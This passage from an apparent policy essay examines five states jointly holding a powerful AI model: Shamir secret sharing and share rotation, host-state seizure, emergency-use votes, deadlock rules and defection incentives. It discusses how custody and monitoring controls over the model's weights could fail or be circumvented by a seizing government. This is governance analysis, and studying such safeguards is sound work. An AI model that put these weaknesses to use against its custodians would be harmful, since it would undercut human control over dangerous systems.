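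Supervision becomes harder as the number of running copies grows. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* observes that monitoring the use of a model means monitoring every running copy, because a single unobserved one is enough for misuse. Gekker and colleagues also acknowledge that even a perfectly sealed device would not stop users from distilling the model from its answers. The custodian could give shorter answers, leave out the model's reasoning and look for users who ask suspiciously systematic questions, but these measures make the service less useful to honest users.

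The model also becomes outdated. If open models catch up within months, users will soon ask for something better than what they can download. The custodian then has to retrain its model, take in a newer one or let the service decline. Retraining would make the custodian a developer. Closing the service would be most faithful to the original treaty, but by now hospitals rely on it and have dismissed some of their own security staff.

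At this point the custodian does roughly what Anthropic did with Mythos, with five governments in place of shareholders. It is not simply an owner, because it still has a duty not to use the model for itself, but "trustee" would be a more accurate name than "custodian". No member proposed abolishing custody. Each step met a practical need, as did the transfers that gradually reduced civilian custody of American bombs.

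### The host state seizes the site

Suppose a new government in the host state sends police to the site. If the model is in sealed storage, they will find an encrypted file and perhaps the host's own share. Even with that share, they would need two more to decrypt the file under the three-of-five rule, and the other four states have strong reasons to refuse. Those states also hold encrypted copies, so they would still have the model if they lost the site.

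They can also make the host's share useless. Shamir's method lets the holders change every share without changing the secret, by choosing a new curve that has the same height at x = 0. In the example, adding 5x + x² to the curve changes the shares of States 1, 2 and 3 from 1, 10 and 1 to 7, 2 and 3, and the new shares still give the secret, 7. If State 1 is the host and has only its old share, combining it with the new shares of States 2 and 3 gives 3·1 − 3·2 + 1·3 = 0 instead of 7. This works only if the other states erase their old shares before the host can get two of them.

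The number of shares required matters again if the four remaining states want to open their own copy. At the same probability of 0.8 each, they succeed 82 per cent of the time if they need three shares and 41 per cent if they need four. If the treaty required all five, the host could keep them out permanently.

If the host seizes a standing service, it gets machines that already have the weights in memory. Protected hardware might delay its engineers, but the host has the building, unlimited time with the chips and the power to arrest the people who know how they work. An enclosure that destroyed its chip when someone opened it would help a good deal, but nobody can buy one yet. Until they can, the other members would have to assume after a seizure that the host had the model.

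Whether a host would do this depends partly on what it could gain. Aarne and Petrie offer a simple calculation for two blocs that have agreed to restrain their AI programmes. Suppose continued cooperation is worth 1 to each bloc, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and a race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe for both. The expected value of breaking the agreement is then 1.5 × 0.9 × the bloc's chance of winning. This exceeds the value of cooperating only if the bloc thinks its chance of winning is above 74 per cent. If winning were worth 2, the threshold would be 56 per cent.

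The model is crude, and it treats defeat as equal to catastrophe. It also concerns entire AI programmes, whereas a single stolen AI model would rarely decide a race. But it suggests why the safety of sealed storage doesn't come only from its guards. An encrypted file barely improves the host's chance of winning, while a running AI model that no other state has might improve it quite a lot.

### One member demands emergency use

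Next, suppose that a member's hospitals come under attack and its government wants the model within the hour. While the model is in sealed storage, the custodian can refuse without much argument because it has no chips or engineers to run it. The member will be angry, and after the attack it will ask for chips at the site "just in case". This request is reasonable, but it is also the first step towards a custodian that runs the model.

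If the custodian already runs approved requests, the obstacle is the vote. Suppose the chance of reaching each government within the hour is 60 per cent, and the chance that it agrees once reached is 80 per cent. Each state then has a 48 per cent chance of approving in time. The chance of getting at least three approvals from the five is 46 per cent, compared with 94 per cent if every government could be reached in time. These numbers are invented, but they show why the members would soon want to approve some uses in advance.

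A narrow emergency rule might let the director start a search at one member's request, but only of software that member operates. The permission would lapse after 48 hours unless three members confirmed it. All five members would receive the results at the same time, so that none could use an emergency to collect secret weapons. But the other four governments would also learn how to break into the first member's hospitals, so some members would probably rather wait for the vote.

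Someone must also judge what counts as defence in the emergency. The member may say that the quickest way to protect its hospitals is to break into the attackers' computers in another country. If the director refuses, patients may go without care for another day, but agreeing would mean using an international body to attack machines on foreign territory, based on one government's claim about who owns them. The treaty could, and probably should, forbid any action outside the member's own systems, but the director would still have to enforce this against a government in the middle of a crisis.

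### The members deadlock

Finally, suppose the members cannot agree on anything. A model in sealed storage then stays locked. States that fear misuse will be content with this, and nobody else loses a service they relied on. The members may also fail to agree on destroying the file, which could then remain for years after it has served its purpose, but an old encrypted file does little harm.

A standing service cannot wait in the same way, because it is either on or off while the states argue. Aarne and Petrie discuss a similar problem for AI chips governed by rules that several states share. In their basic design, every one of those states must sign any change to the rules, and each set of rules expires after a few months. If the chips locked when the rules expired, a single state could refuse to sign and demand concessions from the rest. Aarne and Petrie therefore let a majority extend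 the existing rules without changing them.

The five states could adopt the same arrangement, in which all five would have to agree to new rules for the service, but any three could extend the old ones for another three months. This protects the service from a single holdout, but it also lets any three states satisfied with weak safeguards keep them in place indefinitely. Aarne and Petrie also warn that some states might agree to stricter rules in public and secretly sign an extension of the old ones for use in their own data centres. Requiring a majority makes this harder but does not rule it out.

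They suggest a restrictive set of basic rules that would apply whenever the ordinary rules expired. This would be technically very difficult to implement on chips, but a custodian with a staff could write such rules into its treaty. The custodian might keep searching software that hospitals had already submitted but accept nothing new. A member that used the service less than the others could still gain from a deadlock, because it would lose least from the restrictions and could hold out longest.

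Aarne and Petrie also consider the opposite view, that every major state should have a veto because the dangers of AI affect all of them. For a model that could shut down hospitals, there are good reasons to switch it off when the members disagree. The five states could write that rule into the treaty at the start, before anyone depends on the model. After several years of service, a shutdown would leave their own hospitals exposed, and three of the five would probably find it easier to sign another extension.
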